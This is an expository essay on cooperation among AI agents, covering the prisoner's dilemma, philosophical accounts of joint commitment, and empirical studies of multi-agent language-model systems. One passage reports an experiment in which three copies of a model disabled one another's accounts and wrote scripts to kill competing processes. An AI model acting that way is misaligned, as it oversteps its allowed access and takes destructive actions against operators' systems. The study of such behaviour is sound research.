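# Cooperation among AI agents: what commitment, compromise and breach costs require

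## Agents, shared tasks and the incentive to defect

Cooperation among AI agents is a different problem from dividing up work, because one party may gain by letting the other down. The term "multi-agent system" covers both. When ten agents each summarise one document and a program joins the summaries into a report, no agent needs anything from the other nine. A bad summary spoils one page, and no agent gains by writing one. When two agents working for different firms agree that one firm will deliver a batch of machine parts and the other will pay for it, each firm's result depends on what the other firm's agent does, and either firm could come out ahead if its agent broke the agreement.

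An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps. It calls a tool, such as a web search, and uses the result to choose its next step. Anthropic's June 2025 engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents more briefly as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

### Lead agents and subagents

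Anthropic's system shows how several agents can share a task. When a user asks a question, a lead agent works out a plan, saves it to memory so that it survives a long session, and starts several subagents, which are agents with narrower jobs. Each subagent gets an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and limits on its task. The subagents search at the same time and send their findings to the lead agent, which combines them and decides whether it needs another round. When the question was who sits on the boards of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the lead agent could split the companies among its subagents, and none of them had to know what the others were doing.

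In a parallel pipeline, a program or lead agent splits a task into pieces, agents work on them separately, and the program or lead agent joins the results. In the version Anthropic described, the subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent could not redirect them mid-search. It waited for all of them to finish.

Pipelines can go wrong even when no agent stands to gain from the failure. In an early version, the lead agent gave its subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The engineers responded by having the lead agent write fuller task descriptions, which is the right sort of remedy when every agent serves the same user and some have misunderstood the job.

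### One principal or several

Fuller instructions help much less when the agents have different principals. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of problem. A "vertical" problem arises between a principal and its own agent when the agent does not do what the principal intends. A "horizontal" problem arises between two or more principals, each with preferences that count. Even agents that are perfectly faithful to their principals can be in conflict with each other because their principals are in conflict.

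*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two people who ask their personal assistants to book a holiday. Both assistants try for the same accommodation on the same date, though one user cares most about the beach and the other about public transport. The assistants might bid against each other, or one might give way in return for a payment that it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user. The conflict comes from the users, so it would arise even if both assistants were copies of the same model. Tewolde's 2026 research agenda, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, adds that whoever runs the platform where such agents meet may have little control over the agents' goals. A platform owner therefore can't rely on instructing them all to cooperate.

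Most such situations combine common interest with conflict. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes them by the players' payoffs, meaning how well each player does under each outcome. In a game of pure common interest, whatever raises one player's payoff raises the other's, while in a game of pure conflict, one player's gain is always the other's loss. All other games are mixed-motive games. Dafoe and colleagues point to a catalogue of all the games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst. The great majority of its 144 distinct games include some common interest. The delivery is a mixed-motive game because both firms prefer a completed sale to no sale, but each would do better still by receiving the other's half of the exchange without handing over its own.

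### The prisoner's dilemma

A more detailed version of the example shows how that can wreck a deal both sides want. The supplier's agent controls the parts, and the buyer's agent controls the money. Each must decide whether to send what it promised or keep it, without seeing what the other has done. No court or marketplace will step in afterwards, and the two firms will never deal again. Sending is the cooperative move, while keeping is defection, the game theory term for a move that lets the other player down. The table gives the supplier's payoff first and the buyer's second.

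| | Buyer's agent sends the money | Buyer's agent keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier's agent sends the parts** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Supplier's agent keeps the parts** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma with its usual payoffs. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* has the same four for a card game in which each player lays a card face down and a banker pays out.

If the buyer's agent sends the money, the supplier gets 3 by sending the parts and 5 by keeping them. If the buyer's agent keeps the money, the supplier gets 0 by sending the parts and 1 by keeping them. Keeping the parts is better in both cases, so the supplier's agent does not need to guess what the buyer's agent will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The buyer's agent faces the same payoffs and reaches the same conclusion. Both agents keep what they have and each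 firm gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had sent.

*Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) explains that the dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values. The payoff for defecting alone (5) must exceed the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), which must exceed the payoff for mutual defection (1), which must exceed the payoff for cooperating alone (0). Ordinary exchange produces this order, so any market has to overcome the problem or avoid it. In the encyclopedia's example, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer Rose's red one, Rose would prefer his, and each chooses whether to hand over a cap. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If they swap, each has 3, and if neither hands over a cap, each has 1. If only one does, that person has 0 and the other has 4.

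The dilemma does not require greed either. The payoffs can represent any goals, including those of a charity or, for AI agents, whatever the principal has asked for. Well-behaved agents therefore will not necessarily cooperate. In the delivery game, two agents that each care only about serving their own principal well will both defect.

The outcome in which both defect is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium point as a set of strategies, one for each player, such that each player's strategy earns the most it can while the strategies of the others stay fixed. Put simply, nobody gains by being the only one to change. The four cells of the table are quick to check:

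- If both send, either agent can raise its firm's payoff from 3 to 5 by keeping instead.
- If one sends and one keeps (two of the four cells), the sender can go from 0 to 1 by keeping as well.
- If both keep, an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so neither switches.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players may choose among their moves at random. An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome for the players. One of the small examples in his 1951 paper has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets −10.

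The prisoner's dilemma dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. They doubted that the equilibrium was the natural solution and wanted to know whether real players would settle on it. Repetition changes the incentives, because a player can answer a defection in the next round. Albert Tucker added the prisoners because he needed a story for an audience of psychologists. In his story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each one freedom for testifying against the other. Each prisoner does better by testifying, whatever the other does, but if both testify, both do worse than if both had stayed silent.

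### Why a promise changes nothing

Unlike the prisoners, AI agents can exchange messages before they act, but promising each other to send their halves doesn't change the table of payoffs. Making a promise takes nothing from an agent and doesn't oblige it to do anything. Economists call such messages cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, described as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication".

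Even if the supplier's agent believes the buyer's promise completely, its best response is still to keep the parts, which gives its firm 5 instead of 3. It also has little reason to believe the promise, because the buyer's agent wants the parts to arrive whether or not it means to pay. Delivery gives the buyer 3 instead of 0 if its agent pays, and 5 instead of 1 if its agent cheats. An agent of either kind will therefore promise to pay, so the supplier's agent learns nothing from the promise.

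Talk can be informative, depending on whether the speaker's interests line up with the listener's. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm with a demanding job and an easy one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, who alone knows her ability. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can ask her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, her claim to high ability carries no information, because she would make it either way.

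The same goes for promises about what one will do. In the stag hunt game, two hunters can catch a stag only together. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, each gets 1 if both hunt the stag, a hunter who tries it alone loses 1.2, and hunting a hare is worth 0 whatever the other does. Announcing "stag" works here because a partner who believes it does best by hunting the stag, and then the speaker does too. A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't work this way, because being believed only increases the reward for breaking it.

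In some games between these two, the players want to match each other's choices but disagree about which match is best. *Communication in Games*, Agranov's review of experiments with human subjects, reports one such game in which pairs coordinated 48% of the time without messages, 55% when both players could announce their intentions, and 95% when only one could.

People also cooperate more than the theory predicts. According to Agranov, communication can raise cooperation in social dilemmas. In these games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Farrell and Rabin also note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. The argument against cheap talk is thus about players who consider only their payoffs, and experiments are needed to test whether AI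 agents behave this way.

Communication alone is not enough for players who have an incentive to defect. Nash used the term "cooperative game" only for situations in which players can communicate and form coalitions that an umpire enforces, and the delivery has no umpire. Dafoe and colleagues show how a binding promise could take the umpire's place. If the buyer's agent could commit to paying if and only if the parts are on their way, the supplier's agent would get 3 for sending them and 1 for keeping them, so it would send them. The promise has to be conditional, because if the buyer's agent committed to paying no matter what, the supplier's agent could keep the parts and collect 5.

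### Where the research comes from

Research on groups of interacting programs long predates language models. Dafoe and colleagues trace it to the distributed AI community and to computer simulations of the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the field of multi-agent systems turned from simulating groups to using them for practical problems such as auctions, automated negotiation and disaster response. In 1997 the computer scientist Sarit Kraus argued that the field should study mixed motives as well as pure common interest. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs improve by trial and error in a shared environment, at first focused largely on pure conflict. Its famous successes were in chess, go, StarCraft and two-player poker, where one side's win is the other's loss and neither has a reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues wrote their 2020 paper partly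 to criticise this focus. They proposed a research programme called Cooperative AI, built around the abilities that agents need to understand one another, communicate and make commitments, and around the institutions that support them.

The agents of that time mostly played games. Today's are language models that can book, buy and negotiate. Tomašev and colleagues expect shared technical standards to draw them into an economy of their own. One such standard is the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different makers exchange messages. Early measurements suggest that the old table of payoffs describes these agents rather well. In the CoopEval experiments, reported by Tewolde, six language models played one another in social dilemmas. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), they averaged 0.072 when nothing in the set-up supported cooperation. Recent models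 defected consistently in one-off games, with their step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. Only GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sometimes cooperated. When the experimenters simulated a population in which the better-scoring models spread and the others dwindled, GPT-4o disappeared and the average fell to 0.021.

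## What separates cooperation from working side by side

In a payoff table, "cooperate" is only the name of a move. A supplier's agent cooperates if it sends the parts, whether it does so out of loyalty to the deal or because of a bug. This is enough to score a game, but not to tell whether agents are acting together or just working side by side.

Watching what agents do may not be enough to tell whether they are cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example from the philosopher John Searle in which people scattered around a park run to a central shelter because it has started to rain. In another version, the same people make the same movements as members of a dance troupe giving a performance. The people running from the rain may coordinate a little to avoid colliding, but only the dancers are doing something together.

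### Interlocking plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman uses the participants' intentions to distinguish cooperation from working side by side. In *Shared Cooperative Activity*, first published in 1992, Bratman (1999) points out that two people can paint a house together without cooperating, perhaps because neither knows that the other is working on it, or because each knows and doesn't care. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists the features that Bratman requires as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. In a duet, each singer adjusts to what the other is doing and intends to do, knowing that the other is adjusting too. Both want the duet to succeed, and if one gets lost, the other helps.

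Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives a fuller set of conditions, using two people who share an intention to travel to Boston:

- Each intends that they both make the trip.
- Each intends the trip to come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of the car.
- Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
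- Each will keep the intention if the other does, and only then, other things being equal.
- All this is largely out in the open between them.

Bratman calls plans that fit together "meshing" plans. If one painter plans to paint the house green all over and the other plans to paint it purple, their plans don't mesh, and they don't yet share an intention to paint it.

The conditions don't require a special group mind. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston has to work out how to get there and can't also fly to Paris that day. If the traveller has a companion and intends that they both go, the same demands of ordinary planning apply to the companion's part, so the traveller has reason to help with the companion's luggage and to avoid anything that would keep the companion off the plane. The two can still have different reasons for going.

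### Commitments that nobody can leave alone

Gilbert (1990), in *Walking Together*, argues that people can have matching goals without acting together. In one example, Jack and Sue are walking side by side, and each hopes to continue. They are not yet out for a walk together, because Sue may suspect that Jack would rather be alone, and Jack may suspect the same of Sue. Gilbert thinks it would still not be enough for both goals to be common knowledge, even if Jack and Sue announced them aloud.

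The difference between cooperating and working side by side becomes clear if Jack and Sue are walking next to each other and Jack draws ahead. If they are on a walk together, Sue may call out that he has to slow down, and both understand that she has a right to rebuke him. If they merely have matching goals, Jack is being careless about something he wants, but he doesn't owe it to Sue to slow down. She can predict that he will, but she has no right to demand it.

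Gilbert traces this right to a joint commitment. When Jack asks to join Sue and she says yes, each expresses readiness to pursue the goal with the other. This binds both at the same moment, whereas in an exchange of promises each would be bound by a separate act. Each now owes the other a share of the work, and neither can cancel the arrangement alone. Gilbert (2022) adds in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* that the parties can choose looser terms. For example, two acquaintances who fall into step on Fifth Avenue may understand that they are walking together for as long as it suits them both, in which case either may stop without asking.

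Gilbert's account has the rather strange consequence that people can have a collective goal none of them intends to reach. Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank, but Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway and José plans to complain about his knee. For Gilbert, getting to the bank can still be their collective goal, and each still owes it to the other to keep walking. By Bratman's conditions they share no intention, because neither intends that they arrive. For AI agents, Gilbert's version has the advantage of separating what an agent owes from what it privately plans, so an agent that agrees to pay while planning to cheat still owes the payment.

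### Does cooperation need obligation?

Bratman accepts that people who act together often have obligations to one another, but denies that these obligations are what make it acting together. In a string quartet, each player keeps in time with the others because each intends that they play the piece together. These intentions explain the performance without reference to what the players owe one another. Four admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, could play just as well while insisting that they have no obligations. Bratman also questions whether there could be any obligation if one party had coerced the other, or if the joint activity were torture.

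Gilbert replies that these obligations aren't moral ones. Someone who has one is answerable to a partner, who can demand that they do their part. Partners in a crime can owe each other such obligations even though they ought to abandon the crime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert holds that even someone whose partners coerced them into joining has these obligations. The encyclopedia also reports that many philosophers find the ban on unilateral withdrawal too strong, and it suggests that a commitment that allows a party to withdraw might be more widely accepted.

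Gilbert has a better argument, I think, in the matter of stability.

In *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency* (2022), Gilbert's reply to Bratman, a customer named Dee wants to buy human-like creatures that will carry a heavy table up her steps and play string quartets. One firm builds them to Bratman's design and another to Gilbert's. Dee notices that people can drop their personal intentions at will, so one of Bratman's creatures might change its mind halfway up the steps. Gilbert's creatures understand joint commitment, so they know that they can't cancel it alone and that they risk rebuke if they quit. Dee judges Gilbert's creatures more reliable and buys them.

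The quartet shows that people can cooperate without owing each other anything, at least while they all want the performance. It is an easy case, though, because no player gains by stopping in the second movement. In the delivery game, an agent that sincerely intends to send its half still gains by changing its mind, and interlocking intentions don't protect its partner against that. An obligation would give the partner grounds for complaint but, like a promise, would leave the payoffs unchanged. When agents' principals have conflicting interests, an obligation affects what the agents do only if something gets them to act on it, such as their training or a loss after a breach.

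### The duty to tell a partner

Well-meaning partners can also fail each other because they know different things. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes two drivers, A and B, who form a convoy in which A leads until B knows the way home. Each intends to do this as long as the other does, and both know it. The convoy can fail if A makes a turn and B wrongly concludes that A can no longer lead and makes other plans. It can also fail if B pulls over with car trouble and A drives on, assuming that B now knows the way.

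Their solution builds on a definition of individual commitment. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if it believes *p* is not yet true, wants *p* to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes *p* is true or never will be. It may also drop the goal if its reason for having it, *q*, no longer holds.

The obvious way to extend this to two agents is to replace belief with mutual belief: each believes something, each believes that the other believes it, and so on. But suppose A alone discovers that *p* is impossible. A has to give up the goal, so the two no longer share it, although the definition required them to share it until both knew. Levesque and colleagues therefore require only a "weak goal" of each partner, which an agent has in any one of three situations:

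- It doesn't believe that *p* is true, and wants *p* to become true.
- It believes that *p* is true, and wants this to become mutual belief.
- It believes that *p* will never be true, and wants that to become mutual belief.

Two agents have a joint persistent goal if they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true and that both want it to become true. They must also keep mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* is impossible, or that the condition *q* no longer holds.

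A partner who learns something decisive therefore can't just leave. Once B recognises the road, B has to signal, and A assumes that B is still following until A sees a signal. Levesque and colleagues use the same duty to explain why contracts normally call for something concrete to hand over, since the other party has to be able to see that the work has been done.

The theory assumes that partners can always inform each other eventually. It also describes agents that are already committed, and gives no reason for an agent to commit if it would profit from defecting.

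SharedPlans, which the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed in the 1990s, covers larger tasks. An earlier version covered only activities that broke down directly into actions by single agents, and it didn't address the agents' need to commit to the joint activity. Grosz and Kraus added that commitment and allowed a group to start with an incomplete plan. Members agree on as much of the method as they know and work out the rest as they go. They assign steps to individuals or subgroups, and an agent may contract out an action to another agent. Members also intend that their partners' steps succeed, which gives them a reason to help and not to interfere. SharedPlans has the features that Bratman called for in 1992, in a form that programmers can use.

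### What current systems leave out

Many systems of language-model agents involve little cooperation. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025) uses a standard definition under which an intelligent agent responds to its surroundings, takes initiative and interacts socially with other agents. According to the paper, language models can do the first two. But developers mostly train the models to answer users, then assign them roles through prompts. A controlling program or lead agent, called an orchestrator, coordinates them by passing one model's output to the next. Several of these systems amount to a majority vote.

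La Malfa and colleagues also looked for agents that run asynchronously, each working at its own pace and receiving messages at any time. They found only 22 works that modelled or discussed such interaction, though one public list in the field already had more than 1,400 articles. Their survey ended in 2025, so it doesn't cover the newest systems. Chopra (2025), in *What is a Multi-Agent System?*, similarly criticizes researchers who relabel orchestrated applications as multi-agent systems.

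Goldberg (2024), in *Are multi-LLM-agent systems a thing?*, argues that a system is multi-agent only if at least some of its agents have a private state that other agents can't observe, and this state persists between calls and affects what the agent does. A system in which one agent retrieves documents, another filters them and a third summarises them doesn't qualify, because it would behave the same if the agents were renamed "tools" and a single agent called them. Separate prompts, different models and parallel running don't make it multi-agent either, since a single agent can use all of those.

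Goldberg's example is a coder that sends its work to a verifier, fixes what the verifier objects to, and resubmits it. If the verifier keeps no memory between rounds, it is just a function that the coder calls. If it remembers its earlier objections and compares the new version with the old one, it has a history of its own, and the system passes the test. The two agents can be copies of the same model.

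Private state matters for cooperation because it creates the problem in the convoy, where one partner knows something the other needs to hear. But private state alone isn't enough for cooperation, since a verifier with an excellent memory may have no say in whether it takes the job and no obligation to the coder.

According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a clear result. They struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear place in a hierarchy.

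The researchers had swarms of up to 80 agents spend twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, or proposed changes, but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that agents avoided depending on one another. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files. All the models produced poor games.

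### If one designer sets every goal

There is a good case that the distinction between cooperating and working side by side doesn't matter when one designer writes every prompt, chooses every goal and can restart any agent. The whole system is then one distributed program. Its parts exchange data, as the parts of any program do, and calling this cooperation doesn't help anyone build or repair it. La Malfa and colleagues describe an engineering version of this view, in which orchestrators and fixed workflows are enough to coordinate complex systems and models need no social training. Goldberg adds that a single agent whose parts share everything they know may outperform several agents with private states, because each part can see the whole project.

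The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also offers some support, noting that if someone else's attitudes and behaviour entirely explain what an apparent agent does, there is no longer reason to credit the apparent agent with a mind. Levesque and colleagues prove a formal counterpart, that a joint commitment reduces to an individual one when both parties are the same agent.

That proof doesn't cover every system with one owner, however. Two copies of a model that have read different files hold different beliefs, so one can discover that a task is impossible while the other carries on. Even if their goals are identical, they need a rule for reporting such discoveries. Gilbert also doesn't treat a common owner as an obstacle to joint commitment. In her thought experiment, Dee decides what the creatures will be jointly committed to, and they still owe it to one another to do their parts.

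A single designer can also give agents conflicting goals. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers told three copies of one model to each rewrite the same Python program in a different language, without mentioning the other copies. The copies disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to kill competing processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

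A defender of the one-program view can fairly answer that the program was badly specified and its designer could have fixed it by changing two instructions. That answer works only where somebody knows about the clash and has authority over all the agents.

### Two coding agents on one repository

Suppose one agent writes an online shop's payment function and another writes the checkout page that calls it. The CooperBench benchmark tests pairs of coding agents in situations much like this one.

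In a pipeline, a lead agent decides that the function will take an order number and an amount. It gives each agent a specification and a separate folder. Halfway through, the payment agent finds that the function also needs a currency, because the shop sells abroad. It adds one and mentions this in its final report. The checkout page then fails its tests, so the lead agent starts a new checkout agent with a corrected specification. The mistake wastes some computing time, but neither agent has let the other down, because neither had made a commitment to the other. A pipeline is probably still the best arrangement for a job this size.

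Now suppose the payment agent works for a payments company and the checkout agent works for the shop, and both firms use the repository. The shop wants to open on Friday. The payments company wants code that suits all its customers and a set of tests that the checkout agent is well placed to write. Each agent remembers earlier dealings and knows things the other doesn't, such as how long a delay its firm would tolerate. The payment agent offers to leave the function unchanged until Friday if the checkout agent writes the tests by Wednesday. The checkout agent could refuse and use another payment provider, but it accepts and delivers the tests.

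On Thursday the payment agent discovers the currency problem. By the standard of Levesque and colleagues, it must tell the checkout agent that the function can't stay as it is. Bratman's mutual support also calls for it to look for a change that lets both plans succeed, perhaps making the currency optional so that the existing page still works. If no such change exists, then on Gilbert's account it should ask to be released from the agreement.

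Suppose the payments agent rewrites the function without asking for anything, because another customer will pay its company more for the new version. The checkout agent can rightly object, but the shop still can't open on Friday, and the payments company keeps the tests and the extra money. Anthropic's researchers observe that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Unless the firms have arranged a penalty for the breach, the shop can do nothing but object.

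The following tests separate the two versions of the job. The pipeline has some dependence between its tasks, but it fails the other four.

| Test | What to ask | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Does each agent need the other to do its part? | Bratman makes each party's intention depend on the other's, and Gilbert makes their commitments stand or fall together. |
| Private state | Does each agent keep information that the other can't see, and does it affect later dealings? | Goldberg makes this the minimum for a multi-agent system. Levesque and colleagues base the duty to report on privately held beliefs. |
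| Freedom to refuse | Could the agent have said no? | La Malfa and colleagues ask for autonomy. Goldberg expects it of fully independent agents, which may reject messages. Gilbert requires each party to express readiness, but accepts that coerced parties can be bound. |
| Undertakings that last | Does the agreement survive one party's change of mind? | Gilbert requires the others' consent to end it. Levesque and colleagues keep it in force until both know that the goal is met, impossible or no longer needed. Bratman asks only that each intention last as long as the other's. |
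| Consequences of breach | What happens to an agent that breaks the agreement? | Gilbert gives the other party the right to demand performance and to rebuke. Bratman regards such obligations as common but not essential. Neither requires a material penalty. |

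## Parallel pipelines and what happens when tasks depend on each other

Agents in a parallel pipeline don't have to trust one another as long as their pieces of the task are separate, because none of them needs anything from the rest. When one agent's piece depends on another's, agents have often done worse together than one would have done alone, even when neither had anything to gain by letting the other down.

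### From the split to the final check

Suppose a company wants to know how twelve countries regulate battery recycling. A pipeline splits the question into pieces, assigns each piece to an agent, runs the agents, merges their findings and checks the result. Errors can enter at every step.

The lead agent may split the question in the wrong places. If several of the countries follow the same European Union regulation, several agents will read the same text, and none may check what it leaves to national law. The lead agent may also start too many agents. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. The engineers then added limits to the lead agent's instructions: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

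Vague assignments cause the kind of trouble Anthropic's engineers saw with the semiconductor shortage. One agent might take "recycling rules" to mean targets for collecting old batteries and another might take it to mean quotas for recovered metal, so their answers can't go into the same table.

Any of the agents may misread a source or stop too early. Such a mistake spoils only one country's entry unless all the agents make it, but copies of one model often make the same choices. Anthropic's human testers noticed that its early research agents consistently preferred web pages written to rank well in searches over more authoritative sources such as academic PDFs. Twelve agents with that habit would produce twelve unreliable entries. In one of Anthropic's 2026 experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agreement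 among copies of a model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who worked separately. Copies can also get in one another's way. Agents that had to run jobs on a system with limited bandwidth flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

At the merge, the lead agent works from its subagents' reports and may never see their sources. If a subagent doesn't mention that a country's rule takes effect only in 2028, the lead agent has no way of knowing. Anthropic's system then hands the finished report to a separate agent that finds a source for each claim. That agent can catch an unsupported statement about French law, but it won't notice if the report omits a law because no agent looked for it.

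Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured the effect of checking agents' outputs before combining them. In their "independent" design, a program joined the outputs without comparing them. In their "centralised" design, an orchestrator reviewed them first. On an index of the extra work that failures between agents cause, where a single agent scores 1, independent teams scored 17.2 and centralised teams 4.4. Task failure rates differed much less, at 63% for independent teams, 54% for centralised teams and 53% for single agents.

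### Why separate pieces reward extra agents

It matters whether the pieces are separate. If ten agents each complete a separate piece correctly 95% of the time, the merged report will have 9.5 correct pieces on average, and it will be ready soon after the slowest agent finishes.

Now suppose the ten pieces are steps, and each step uses the result of the one before. A single agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the chain about 60% of the time. Giving each step to a different agent saves no time, since each has to wait for the one before, and it adds nine handovers. If each handover loses something essential 5% of the time, the chance of success drops to about 38%.

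Web research is often closer to the first case. On Anthropic's internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. It did especially well on broad questions with many independent leads. Running three to five subagents at once, each using several tools in parallel, cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

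A single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens. That can still be a good reason to use a team, because several agents can together read more text than fits into one agent's context window, the limited amount a model can take in at once. But to find out whether dividing the work itself helps, experimenters have to let the single agent use as many tokens as the team.

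### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Kim and colleagues did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, and gave each team member fewer turns so that the totals matched. Besides the independent and centralised teams, they tried "decentralised" teams, in which the agents debated with one another, and "hybrid" teams, which had an orchestrator and some direct messages between members. The table shows average success rates, with the change from the single agent in brackets.

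| Task | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Work in a computer terminal | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
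| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

Several agents could work on a financial question at once, with one studying the news and regulation, another a company's official filings and a third the effects on its operations. A single agent had to study these one after another and ran out of turns. The Minecraft tasks couldn't be usefully divided. To make a wall from diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and everyone could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was useful, and the others' messages took up tokens it could have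 used for the job.

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but that average combines large gains and large losses. The financial result is the most important evidence for pipelines, because the teams outperformed single agents there without a larger budget.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the software and terminal tests. It is less certain as a general law, because the study covers only six benchmarks and the term that represents this effect is no longer statistically reliable when the analysis allows for the similarity of results within each benchmark. The 45% threshold also comes from 2025 models and may not apply to newer ones.

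Communication increases quickly as a team grows. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task, and the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results gives about 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in web development, the number of tokens per agent was lowest at around eight agents and rose after that, though a team of eight does not necessarily build the best website.

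Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that a single agent has in view, and *M* the messages that agents in a team pass on. The team writes *M* on the basis of *C*, so *M* can't contain more information about the answer than *C* does:

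*I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)*

Here *I* stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A single agent could write a team's messages to itself and draw any conclusion the team could draw from them. It can also go back to anything the messages left out.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of all the information it is given. Real models don't, so Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require several facts in succession. They compared a single agent with five team designs on equal budgets of "thinking tokens", the text a model writes while working out an answer. With 1,000 thinking tokens, single agents answered an average of 41.8% of the questions correctly. The best team design, in which two agents answered separately and then criticised each other, reached 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the gap almost closed: single agents reached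 42.6% and the best team design 42.3%.

The answers also show information getting lost before the final answer. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with a team that worked in sequence, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and in 23 of these the team had the correct answer somewhere in its working but left it out of the final answer. The single agent made the same mistake on 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

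Teams caught up when the experimenters corrupted the single agent's context. With 70% of the words replaced by random ones, a team working in sequence did clearly better than the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put teams ahead.

None of this contradicts Anthropic's results. Tran and Kiela's agents reasoned about text without tools, whereas a research agent has to find its material, which may not fit in one context window. When it doesn't fit, no single agent has all of *C* in its context, and the inequality doesn't apply.

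### Swarms that share what they find

Agents that work on separate pieces can still benefit from one another's discoveries. Anthropic tested this by instructing each of 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. With Claude Mythos Preview, the agents sharing a forum found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked independently.

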